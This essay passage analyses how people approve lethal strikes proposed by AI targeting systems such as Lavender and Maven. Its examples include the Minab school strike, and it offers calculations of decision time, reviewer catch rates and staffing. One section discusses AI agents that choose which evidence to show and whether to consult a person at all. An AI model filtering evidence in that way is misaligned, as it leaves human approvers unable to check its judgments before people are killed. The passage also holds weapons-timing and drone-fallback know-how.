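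The Navy's findings indicate that Aegis held data that should have led the crew to conclude the aircraft was a civilian airliner, but the crew had to interpret the data. Kahn and colleagues, who present the case as algorithm aversion, make the stronger claim that Aegis itself identified the aircraft as an airliner, which the findings don't support. On either account, a named person with full authority approved the engagement, and better software alone would not have saved the passengers, because someone needed to read the altitude aloud from the screen.

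During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries misidentified and shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. A Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the aircraft did not answer the electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and had covered too little about spotting false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

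Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, partly caused by a practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software. It noted that the batteries had engaged nine ballistic missiles during a campaign with some 41,000 allied flights. With so few missiles among so many friendly aircraft, crews had good reason to doubt any single alarm, but nobody had taught them to do so.

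### Twenty seconds for Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and its Hebrew partner Local Call reported on Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The report's sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people early in the war, and that a check of a sample had found it right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

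A reviewer who checks only that the target is male will catch a woman the system has mistaken for a militant, but not a male police officer or a man using a militant's old phone. If the officers' account is right, the approval gave almost no protection against the most likely errors.

The Israeli army denied this, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong. Drawing on a *Washington Post* investigation, they attribute the use of Lavender to the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

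Their explanation does not clarify the reviewer's role. If a commander decides that a certain score is good enough and staff then approve nearly everyone above it, the commander made the real decision by choosing the score, however long each review takes. The army could settle much of the dispute by publishing how many candidates its analysts rejected and why. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, since it proposed people as targets and others carried out the strikes. But a drone that finds its own targets would put its approver in the same position.

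### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, according to Egypt Independent.

The evidence that American forces carried out the strike is strong. An American official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary US assessment found the United States at fault. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that in September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible and that the strike was a war crime. According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), an article for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, the mission rejected the idea that a weapon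 aimed at the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident. The mission called the strike an indiscriminate attack, a crime that does not require the attackers to have known that the building was a school. By late November the Pentagon had not published its own findings.

Several reports also agree that the intelligence was out of date. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the compound. A wall had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times. The school also had its own website. According to a *Los Angeles Times* report summarised by The Decoder, an American analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but others missed the analyst's note, and the military's systems did not share information with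 one another. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the failures went back years and involved several layers.

AI's part is much less certain. According to the Arms Control Association, American officials have said that Maven helped identify priority targets and choose weapons in the campaign. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not create targets directly. These reports do not establish that software proposed the school as a target. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether it had. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, declined to discuss AI's role with The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) while the investigation continued.

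Some accounts blame excessive reliance on AI, but the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* hold people responsible, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target. The fairest reading for now is that AI sped up the campaign as a whole and old data probably led to this strike, but any direct link between the two is an allegation.

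The old data matter more for designing an approval rule than the dispute over the chatbot. Semafor notes that recent satellite images showed the new walls and a separate entrance, but that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new images with old ones. Even an approver who studied the old file for an hour could still have approved the strike.

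### A thousand nominations

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer rejects 60 per cent of the wrong targets and 5 per cent of the valid ones. The reviewer therefore stops 60 wrong strikes, lets 40 through, and blocks 45 of the 900 valid strikes. The next table keeps the 5 per cent rate fixed and changes the share of wrong targets the reviewer catches.

| Share of wrong nominations caught | Wrong strikes that go ahead | Valid strikes blocked | Wrong strikes as a share of all strikes |
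|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 0 | 10.0% |
| 5% | 95 | 45 | 10.0% |
| 20% | 80 | 45 | 8.6% |
| 45% | 55 | 45 | 6.0% |
| 60% | 40 | 45 | 4.5% |
| 90% | 10 | 45 | 1.2% |

Suppose 10 per cent of nominations are wrong and the reviewer rejects 5 per cent of the valid ones. A reviewer who also catches only 5 per cent of the wrong ones does no better than rejecting nominations at random. At a catch rate of 45 per cent, the reviewer blocks one valid strike for every wrong one stopped, which is worthwhile for a force that thinks killing the wrong people is worse than missing a target. If the force considers a wrong strike as bad as five missed targets, review is worthwhile above a catch rate of 9 per cent, before counting the time it takes.

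If a wrong strike is as bad as ten missed targets, using the list without review does more harm than good, because the 100 wrong strikes count as 1,000 missed targets and only 900 strikes are valid. The force should then either review the list or not use it. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the wrong targets leaves 40 wrong strikes, which count as 400, against 855 valid ones, so a commander could defend using the reviewed list.

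Fatigue can greatly reduce the number of errors a reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors in the first 200 nominations but only 20 per cent in the other 800, 72 wrong strikes go ahead, compared with 40 if he or she catches 60 per cent throughout. A reviewer can also miss every error of one kind, which an average catch rate does not show. If 30 of the 100 errors come from an old database that the reviewer also consults, he or she may miss all 30, however many of the others he or she catches.

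If better software makes only 10 wrong nominations in 1,000, the same reviewer stops 6 wrong strikes and blocks about 50 valid ones. People also check less carefully when a machine is nearly always right, so the reviewer would probably catch a smaller share of the errors. A force with very good software may do better to spend most of its reviewers' time on strikes near civilians, where an error does the most harm.

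A force can't fill in this table unless it finds out which of its strikes were wrong. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia. It found that civilian harm had increased, and it found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. The increase is a reason not to assume that a person and a machine together must be safer, though it doesn't prove that the AI was at fault.

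### Evidence the software did not choose

The best-supported remedy is to give approvers something to check the recommendation against. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the software's output and verify it independently. Explanations can backfire if they are too simple or too demanding, especially for people who know little about AI. For example, a neat explanation of why the software identified a truck as a radar may persuade the operator more than it informs them.

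Independent evidence has to come from a different source and, for buildings, be recent. In Minab, the useful check would have been a current satellite image beside an old one, with any new wall or entrance marked. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence since the strike. Software is well suited to comparing thousands of images a day, which no staff could do by hand. But if it takes a building's purpose from the same old record, it will confirm the mistake and make it seem more certain.

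A second reviewer helps on the same condition. If either reviewer could refuse a strike, two people who each catch 60 per cent of errors would together catch 84 per cent, provided their mistakes were unrelated. Only 16 wrong strikes would go ahead, but the reviewers would also block about 88 valid ones. Two people looking at the same misleading file will catch far less than 84 per cent of errors.

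The order in which people see information also matters. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways to slow people down in an online experiment. The 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with AI advice. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to ask for it, and others had to wait for it. Taken together, these designs led people to accept wrong advice less often than ordinary explanations did. People also liked them less, so a unit that adopts them should expect complaints. A drone operator could name the object in the raw video before the software's label appears, which takes a few seconds and keeps the operator practised at identifying objects.

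### Reasons, time and workload

Requiring approvers to give a reason can help if someone might later ask them about it. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students in a simulated flight task made fewer errors with an automated aid if they were told they would have to justify their accuracy or overall performance. This only indirectly supports making approvers type a reason on a screen. Like the spoken exchange drafted for Australian commanders, a typed reason needs to include a fact that the approver has checked, not just "valid target".

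A minimum review time prevents the quickest unthinking approvals. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado might have held fire if their procedure had made them wait for one more update of the radar track. But a delay alone doesn't make approvers examine the evidence, because they can watch the countdown instead. Delay is also dangerous when a missile is on its way. A sensible rule would set a longer minimum for a parked truck or a building than for an incoming weapon, and would count the time from when the evidence appears. Giving the approver a task during the wait, such as finding the nearest civilian building, would also help.

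Workload limits have firmer support, since Parasuraman and his colleagues found that people missed failures when they had other tasks to do. A drone unit can't learn from their study how many requests an hour are too many, so it has to find out in exercises, by watching how the catch rate changes over a shift. The limit then determines how many approvers the unit needs. The rule also needs to cover requests above the limit. Under per-action approval they wait, and some targets will escape. Giving them a lighter check instead would keep the approver from being overloaded but wouldn't protect the people near the target.

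### Practice at catching errors

General lessons about AI are probably not enough, judging by the doctors in Pakistan. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested more specific training in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008). Some trainees saw an automated aid fail during practice, while others were only told that it could. Those who had seen it fail checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, but they could still follow a wrong diagnosis.

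Approvers should practise on the mistakes their own software makes, such as mistaking lorries under trees for launchers. They also need plenty of correct nominations, because a crew that sees an error every third time will learn to refuse too often. Instructors can then score both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. They should use deliberately false nominations only in exercises and audit tests, never in a live queue where a weapon could act on them. Approvers should also spend some time identifying targets with the software off, so that they practise the manual skills that Senator Kelly's proposed tests would measure.

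### Permission to say no

Freedom to refuse has the least evidence behind it, although the idea is hard to argue with. The comparison with civil aviation is discouraging. Airlines commonly promise not to punish pilots who abandon a landing, yet the Flight Safety Foundation found that crews continue about 97 per cent of approaches that don't meet the standard for stability. The promise doesn't outweigh habit, schedule pressure and the captain's desire to land.

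A commander can also remove pressure to approve strikes. The unit should not rank approvers by how quickly they decide or how many strikes they approve. If an approver refuses a request, the commander should not pass it to someone more willing unless there is new evidence. When a refusal turns out to have been wrong, the commander should first ask what the approver saw, and should discipline only carelessness or bad faith.

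Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people usually blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, so an approver with nothing to lose by refusing may refuse too often, which would endanger friendly troops. The unit should review a sample of refusals as well as approvals, and tell approvers that it reviews both.

### When software has already interpreted the evidence

All these remedies work only if the approver can still reach the evidence. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that this is not the case with some AI agents, which are systems that use a large language model to plan and carry out tasks with other tools. An agent that combines battlefield data can decide which drone to send for another look, which report to trust and whether to consult a person at all. By the time an approver sees the result, the agent has made the judgments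 that largely determine the answer. Davidovic concludes that human judgment becomes ineffectual in that part of the kill chain, and that using agents to combine data or manage battles in lethal settings cannot be justified now or in the foreseeable future.

In one of her examples, a radar measures a vehicle at 45 miles an hour and a camera tracks one at 38. An agent may reasonably conclude that both have detected the same vehicle and that delay and viewing angle explain the difference. If there are two vehicles, the approver's screen now shows only one. The approver can inspect that vehicle carefully and never learn that a family car is driving behind it.

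Commanders have always relied on other people's interpretations, but an AI agent's are harder to check than a staff officer's. Both decide which reports to leave out of a briefing, but the commander can ask the officer what was left out and often knows how far to trust that officer. An agent is also harder to test than older software, which combined data by fixed rules that engineers could test in advance. Because an agent can change its approach with the situation, a good result in one test is weaker evidence of how it will handle the next case. It can explain itself on request, but a fluent explanation may only add to misplaced trust.

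Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have gone with such agents. But in its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon promises agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". She considers banning the uses she objects to but rejects the idea as unrealistic.

Her conclusion seems too strong for the radar truck if the operator has live video from a camera the agent doesn't control and enough time to check the area around the truck. It is much more convincing when the agent has identified the target mainly by inference, for example by linking a house to a militia through intercepted calls and patterns of movement. The approver then has only the agent's account to examine.

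A rule can treat these two cases differently. It can let agents search and sort, but require them to show the approver any conflicting evidence about what the object is, where it is or who is nearby, even if they think they have resolved the conflict. It can also require the approver to see at least one piece of original evidence that the agents neither selected nor summarised. If the approver cannot get such evidence, they should refuse the request.

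## Calculating how much time and staff approval needs

Every check an approver makes takes time. To judge whether a force has enough time and staff for those checks, it helps to first calculate how long one decision can take and how many people must be deciding at once.

The time available for a decision is the time until the target strikes or escapes, minus the time needed to detect it, identify it, send the information to the approver and get a weapon to it. If no time is left, a person can't approve that engagement in time, however good the procedure is.

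### A missile coming over the horizon

Ships have some of the tightest time budgets. A missile that flies just above the waves stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is close. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly, so engineers calculate as if the Earth's radius were a third larger than it is, according to RF Cafe's *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight*, an extract from an electronic warfare handbook. In metric units, the formula is:

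d = 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

Here d is the greatest distance in kilometres at which the radar can detect the missile, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. A radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 27.6 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in 92 seconds. At 900 metres per second it takes 31 seconds.

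The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. Suppose they want to destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres away so that debris doesn't hit the ship, and their interceptor flies at 1,000 metres per second. The times for the crew's other steps are also assumed.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon to ship | 92 s | 31 s |
| Minus the last 5 km | 17 s | 6 s |
| Minus detection and tracking | 8 s | 8 s |
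| Minus identification | 5 s | 5 s |
| Minus sending the order and launching | 2 s | 2 s |
| Minus the interceptor's flight | 5 s | 5 s |
| **Left for the decision** | **55 s** | **5 s** |

In 55 seconds, a trained officer can look at the track, ask a question and decide. The officer has just over 40 seconds to decide if the crew wants time for a second shot after a miss. Against the faster missile, even an instant decision leaves no time to see whether the first shot worked before firing another. Five seconds is enough to confirm what the crew already expects but not to investigate a doubt, so a ship facing such missiles needs some substitute for individual approval.

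A faster missile also travels further during each second of delay. In a worked example from Boord and Hoffman's *Missile Defense Problem*, a missile flying at the speed of sound comes 3.4 kilometres closer during a ten-second reaction time, and one flying three times as fast comes 10.3 kilometres closer. The interceptor in the example also flies at the speed of sound and then needs 76 seconds to meet the slower missile, so in that case a faster interceptor would save much more time than a faster decision would.

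Earlier detection can help even more. By the same formula, a radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres could detect the sea-skimming missile from about 235 kilometres, giving the ship 13 minutes' warning of the slower missile and more than four minutes of the faster one. According to the handbook, most aircraft radars lack the power to detect small objects at such distances, so the real gain would be smaller. Still, a navy with only five seconds for a decision should consider improving its sensors as well as changing its approval rule.

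A ship's crew has less time for checks in coastal waters, where it most needs them. Ousborne (1993), in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, explained that clutter from nearby land shortens the distance at which radar can pick out a missile, and that heavy civilian air and sea traffic makes identification harder.

American captains have made such decisions in combat. Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*, a transcript of a CBS report from February 2024, quotes Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS *Mason*, on defending against Houthi ballistic missiles that travelled at about five times the speed of sound. Smith said he could see them one to two minutes before impact and had 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do. His ship and three others had shot down more than a dozen. These missiles approach from high altitude, so the horizon limits detection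 less than it does for a sea-skimmer.

The Red Sea record shows that a person can approve an engagement in 15 seconds if the crew has practised and the question is narrow. It is weaker evidence of how quickly people can answer harder questions, such as whether an approaching aircraft is an airliner. The crew of the *Vincennes* got that question wrong with several minutes to decide.

### Launchers that leave and buildings that stay

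On land, approval often has to come before the target drives away. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews could fire a Scud missile and move the launcher in less time than American forces needed to find it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003).

Suppose a launcher stays in place for 15 minutes after it comes into a drone's view. The drone needs two minutes to spot it, and the operator needs three to identify it. The drone then takes four minutes to get into position, and its missile flies for half a minute. That leaves five and a half minutes for the decision. If the drone moves into position while the operator is checking the target, the operator gains another four minutes. The calculation should subtract only the steps that delay the next one, so doing steps at the same time can free more time than rushing the approver.

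Sometimes the weapon is too far away to strike in time, even if nobody has to approve the strike. Major General Daniel Leaf, then responsible for the US Air Force's operational requirements, told the magazine that no data link could produce a nine-minute kill chain with an aircraft 20 minutes from the target.

A planned strike on a building allows far more time for approval. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a 72-hour timeline for planning the US military's daily air missions. An hour-long review of one building takes 1.4 per cent of that time. Staff can review many buildings at the same time, and if they find a problem they can usually move the strike to another day.

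Commanders may still leave too little time, Burak Oktenli argues in RUSI's *The Hour That Worked*, which compares two American operations against Iran. Planners had spent years matching weapons to targets before the bombing of three nuclear sites in June 2025, so the crews carried out decisions that others had made without time pressure. Oktenli argues that faster targeting in the much larger campaign of 2026 removed the time when someone would have checked the old data on the school in Minab.

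He acknowledges that a few nuclear sites watched for years are easier to check than thousands of new targets. Nobody has shown publicly that a slower process would have caught the error. But the school had been in the same place for years, so any shortage of time came from the campaign plan. A commander may have a good reason, such as surprise, to strike a thousand places on the first day. Staff can still finish the reviews before the first strike, and the commander can leave out any building they haven't finished checking.

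### Three approvers or thirty

The minimum number of approvers is the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each approval takes. For example, sixty requests in ten minutes is six a minute. Three people will be busy the whole time if each approval takes 30 seconds, and thirty will be if each takes five minutes.

The time per approval therefore matters as much as the number of targets. A planner who allows 30 seconds for each approval is assuming that someone else has already gathered the evidence, checked how old it is and looked for civilians. If the approver has to do that work, three people won't be enough.

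False alarms take up time too. In the earlier example, software sent the operator 29 requests, of which only 9 concerned a real radar. At five minutes per request, the operator would spend 100 minutes examining the other 20 trucks. Software that raised fewer false alarms would reduce the number of approvers needed without shortening any review.

Three people can keep up with six requests a minute, at an average of 30 seconds per review, only if the requests arrive at regular intervals and every review takes the same time. In practice, approvers are sometimes idle, and they can't use that time to review four requests that arrive together later. The busier they are on average, the less idle time they have to clear a backlog.

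A standard queueing formula shows how quickly delays grow. For one approver, the average wait before a review starts is the review time multiplied by the share of time the approver is busy, then divided by the share of time the approver is free. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that some reviews take much longer than others. With an average review of 30 seconds, it gives these waits:

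| Share of time busy | Requests per hour | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 seconds |
| 80% | 96 | 2 minutes |
| 90% | 108 | 4.5 minutes |
| 95% | 114 | 9.5 minutes |

Going from 108 requests an hour to 114 more than doubles the wait. A few more drones could make the queue unmanageable, even though a commander who sees an approver working calmly at 90 per cent of capacity may think there is room for them.

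Spare approvers sharply reduce the wait. On the same assumptions, requests arriving at six a minute would wait an average of about 15 seconds with four approvers and less than 4 seconds with five. With only three, the backlog would tend to grow for as long as requests kept coming.

But an enemy who understands the rule will try to make the requests arrive together. If all sixty arrive at once, three approvers need ten minutes to review them. If the targets are missiles that leave 55 seconds for a decision, each approver can finish only one 30-second review in time, so reviewing every missile separately would take sixty approvers, more than any ship will carry for that purpose. A mass attack on a ship is therefore the hardest case for per-action approval, and even the slower missiles can make such approval impractical.

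A force also has to fill these posts day and night. Keeping five approvers on duty takes ten people if they work twelve-hour shifts without days off, or about twenty-one if they work forty hours a week. Each of them also needs the authority to approve engagements. During the war against Islamic State, according to an Air & Space Forces Magazine account, generals first passed the authority to approve strikes down to one-star officers who oversaw the strike cells in Baghdad and Erbil. The cells did not have enough approvers to approve strikes around the clock until a new commander extended that authority to colonels a year later.

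### How many drones one person can manage

Planners often want to know how many vehicles one person can manage, rather than how many requests. Robotics researchers call this number "fan-out". *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives a formula that goes back to work by Olsen and Goodrich in 2003:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with it. If a drone can search for nine and a half minutes before it needs 30 seconds of attention, one person can manage 20 drones. If each approval takes five minutes, the same person can manage about three.

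*FleetScape* (2026) estimated these times from preliminary trials of a system for supervising inspection drones. A drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Replanning its route took about 51 seconds, taking manual control 38, and approving a take-off 5. Take-offs made up about half of these interactions, so the average interaction lasted between 22 and 28 seconds. This gives a fan-out of roughly nine to twelve drones per operator.

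*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an early experiment with simulated search robots in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. The experimenters expected this number to depend heavily on the task, and the 2014 paper found tasks with no such limit. US civil aviation rules are much stricter and, as *GURU* notes, allow a person to fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver.

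Fan-out is a poor basis for deciding how many armed drones to give an approver. It describes a person who is busy all the time, which is when queues become very long. It also assumes that robots need help at different moments, but twelve drones that find the same convoy may all send requests within seconds. "Acceptable performance" usually means that the robots keep doing their job, and a person could achieve that with twenty drones by approving everything they proposed.

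Sending one command to several robots raises fan-out, the number of robots one person can control, because the person spends less time on each. That works well for telling drones where to search. But using one command to permit several robots to strike replaces individual approval with group approval, and the approver has to look at every object in the group. A unit should probably calculate separate limits for steering drones and approving strikes, then give the two jobs to different people if one person can't do both.

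### What Maven changed

The twenty-person cell that used Maven to match a cell of more than two thousand people belonged to the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) traces how the corps developed its version of the system during a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets. Soldiers practised finding, identifying and ranking targets and assigning them to units.

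Probasco set out to explain how the army and its contractors built the system, and practice targets have no bystanders near them who could be hurt. Her comparison of the two cells is therefore much better evidence about labour than about accuracy.

Army leaders then hoped to reach 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to choose or dismiss a target. If all 20 people did nothing but decide, each decision could take 72 seconds. If only five had the authority to approve, they would have 18 seconds for each. At five minutes per decision, the army would need at least 83 approvers. Anyone who proposes such a rate should state which arrangement they intend.

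The 2026 campaign against Iran was fast, but much slower than that. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls the 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system. It also cites an unnamed official at the US agency responsible for satellite imagery, who said computer vision made targeting ten times faster and large language models made it another five times faster. It is unclear which steps the official meant.

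A fairly small staff working in parallel could carefully review 1,000 targets in a day, even though that averages one every 86 seconds. Spending half an hour on each target would take 500 hours of work, which requires 21 people working at any given time, or 63 people on eight-hour shifts. Three independent half-hour reviews of each target would take about 190 people on the same shifts. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, puts the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. At that pace, one half-hour review of each target would need only about seven people at a time.

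Those numbers leave out the analysts who gather evidence for the reviewers, and qualified people are scarce. Still, the numbers are small for a major military campaign. If reviewers had too little time for each planned target, the number of targets alone doesn't explain why.

### Where the time goes

During NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, approving a target took 14 days on average, according to *Compressing the Kill Chain*. The delay came from negotiations among the more than a dozen governments that had a say. People who call approval the bottleneck often point to cases like this, in which it took days or weeks, but a rule that one named officer must approve each engagement would not have required those negotiations.

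*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Automatic Target Recognition to Accelerate Deliberate Targeting* (Beckett, 2020) draws on interviews with five American officers who knew the process for planned strikes in the war against Islamic State. It identifies three main causes of delay: too few people to process intelligence, too few surveillance aircraft, and repeated vetting of the same targets. One officer said targets went through at least seven organisations. Another described different offices repeating the intelligence review, the choice of weapon and the estimate of civilian harm.

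One of Beckett's interviewees recalled waiting weeks for higher headquarters to approve the choice of weapons. The strike cell eventually invented a shortcut that allowed some strikes in as little as three hours. Five interviews can't show how common each delay was, and Beckett was arguing for more automation. But his findings partly support the complaint about approval. Layers of approval slowed the campaign badly, so a force should be able to save a lot of time by removing duplicate reviews while keeping one well-informed approver.

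In other accounts, most of the time goes on work before the decision. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, told an interviewer that before such software his staff spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. His figures are a recollection rather than a measurement. CSET's research on other military planning similarly found that the main obstacle to useful AI tools was access to data, much of it stuck in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

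Communication can take longer than deciding, and it can be sped up without anyone giving up a decision. Leaf described a training flight in which British pilots took about ten minutes to find a target from spoken directions. American pilots in a similar exercise received the target's location through a data link and took less than one minute. A US general cited by Brennan said that during the 2026 campaign, AI cut the time needed to get intelligence to aircrew from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

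A crew with two minutes to respond to an attack can lose most of that time before an approver has anything to decide. Station HYPO reconstructs the Iraqi attack on the frigate USS *Stark* in 1987. The crew in the ship's operations room missed the Iraqi aircraft's turn towards the ship. A lookout saw the first missile launch two minutes before impact, but took it for a distant object on the surface. The lookout later reported an incoming missile, seconds before it hit, but nobody passed the report to the officer in charge of the ship's weapons.

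Poor evidence also causes some of the delay at the approval stage. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter* observed in 2002 that ambiguous data lengthens targeting decisions. If an approver spends ten minutes asking for a clearer picture, a timing chart may show this as a ten-minute approval delay. A better camera would shorten that delay, but removing the approver would let the weapon strike while the data was still ambiguous.

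The claim that approval is the bottleneck becomes more plausible as AI speeds up everything else. Suppose a strike takes 60 minutes, including five for approval. Eliminating approval would save 8 per cent of the time. If software then cut the other 55 minutes to five, approval would take up half of the total. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the 2026 campaign, said that AI could turn work that once took hours or days into seconds, while people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. If he is right about the speed-up, those decisions will take up a growing share of the time. That alone is no reason to cut them, because a strike that includes five minutes for approval may still happen soon enough if the target will be there for an hour.

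### Whether the faster side wins

The competitive argument against requiring approval is that an enemy with no such rule will shoot first. Hart (2025) makes the military case for speed in *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*. Hart is a retired British air vice-marshal who advises Oracle, which sells cloud computing, and he recommends a cloud-based system. He points out that NATO struggled to strike 20 to 30 targets a day in Libya in 2011, and that a war with a major power would demand hundreds. Some targets, such as enemy artillery and missile systems, would require a response faster than people can decide.

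The Libyan figure is weak evidence of how much time and staff individual approval needs. Half an hour on each of 30 targets is 15 hours of work, which two people could do in a day. Hart attributes the limit to a shortage of trained targeting staff, outdated systems, and legal and political friction among allies. His point about artillery is stronger because a gun that has just fired may move within minutes, and it can kill people until someone destroys it.

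A delay matters more in such a duel when the enemy's weapon arrives sooner. If two missile boats detect each other at the same moment from 40 kilometres apart, and their missiles fly at 300 metres per second, the missiles take 133 seconds to arrive. If one boat fires at once and the other waits 30 seconds for approval, the slower boat still launches well before the first missile reaches it. If the boats are 10 kilometres apart and their missiles fly at 900 metres per second, the missiles arrive in 11 seconds, and a crew that waits 30 seconds will probably never fire.

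A drone that can circle or turn back may lose no time, because it can fly towards the target while the approver decides and attack only once approval arrives. An artillery shell's strike can't be delayed after firing. An enemy that doesn't require approval therefore gains the most in short-range fights with fast weapons, and very little against buildings, bridges or parked vehicles.

The 2026 campaign shows why speed should not be mistaken for victory in a war as a whole. Cooper says American forces achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days. But nearly nine months after the war began, O'Connor reported that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and tankers in the Strait of Hormuz.

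According to Cooper, the side that moved at an extraordinary pace in the campaign kept people in charge of the final decisions. This is some evidence that people can make the final decisions at that pace, though it doesn't show how carefully they made them. The campaign also doesn't show what would happen if one side required approval and the other didn't.

A force could run its own test by staging the same exercise twice, once with approvers reviewing each request and once with an umpire granting every request immediately. Observers would count the targets that escaped, the friendly units lost and the strikes on the wrong object. They would also record when each target appeared, when the request to strike it reached the approver and when the weapon arrived. If most of the escaped targets had left before anyone received a request, the force would know to spend on sensors and communications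 first.

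## What to do when an attack is too fast or the link is lost

Sometimes nobody can approve an engagement because there is too little time or the link has failed. A ship's crew facing a very fast missile has the evidence on its screens but only seconds to judge it. The operator of a jammed drone may have hours but can't see the target or send a decision. Some remedies that suit the ship would be dangerous if used with the drone, so a force should decide before launch what each weapon will do in either situation.

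### Holding fire, or finishing an approved strike

The simplest fallback is to hold fire. This protects anyone near the target, but the target may escape. If the target is a missile about to hit a ship, sailors may die.

An armed drone that loses its link and holds fire still needs somewhere to go. It can circle until the link returns or its battery runs low. It can fly home, although jamming of satellite navigation may send it off course, and the enemy may follow it to its crew. If it lands anywhere else, it should disarm its warhead first to protect civilians who might find it. It can also destroy itself to avoid capture, but the crew has to plan where the explosion and debris would do no harm.

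Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, reads the Pentagon's directive as already requiring a weapon to self-destruct or return to base if it can't complete its mission within its limits and can't get new instructions from an operator. He considers this an extra burden for units with unreliable communications. The burden is lighter under mission approval, because the weapon can keep attacking within its limits without a link.

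Many forces will want a drone to finish an engagement that a person approved before the link failed. The risk depends mostly on how much longer the drone has to fly. At 100 kilometres an hour, a small drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, and little will usually change in that time. A long-range drone that loses its link 50 kilometres from a parked launcher needs another 20 minutes at 150 kilometres an hour. By then the launcher may have left and a bus may have parked in its place. A rule should therefore set a maximum time for finishing a strike without a link, and the approval should end sooner if the drone loses its lock on the target.

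### Keeping the approver connected

Moving the approver closer to the weapon makes the link harder to jam. In open space, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so an approver who moves from ten kilometres to five kilometres from a drone delivers four times as much power to it with the same transmitter. The enemy then needs a stronger jammer or a closer one. But moving closer also puts the approver in more danger. The Institute for the Study of War, citing Ukrainian military sources, reports that Russian forces hunt for Ukrainian drone operators.

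Another solution is to replace the radio link with a thin optical fibre that the drone unreels as it flies. The fibre carries video to the operator and commands to the drone. Radio jamming doesn't affect it, so the operator can keep watching and call off the strike until the last moment. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a Ukrainian technology executive, told Euromaidan Press that Russia's fibre-optic drones had turned out to be far more effective than AI-based targeting. But the fibre limits the drone's range, so it would not suit a drone that flies 200 kilometres to its target. It can also snag or break, so the drone still needs a fallback.

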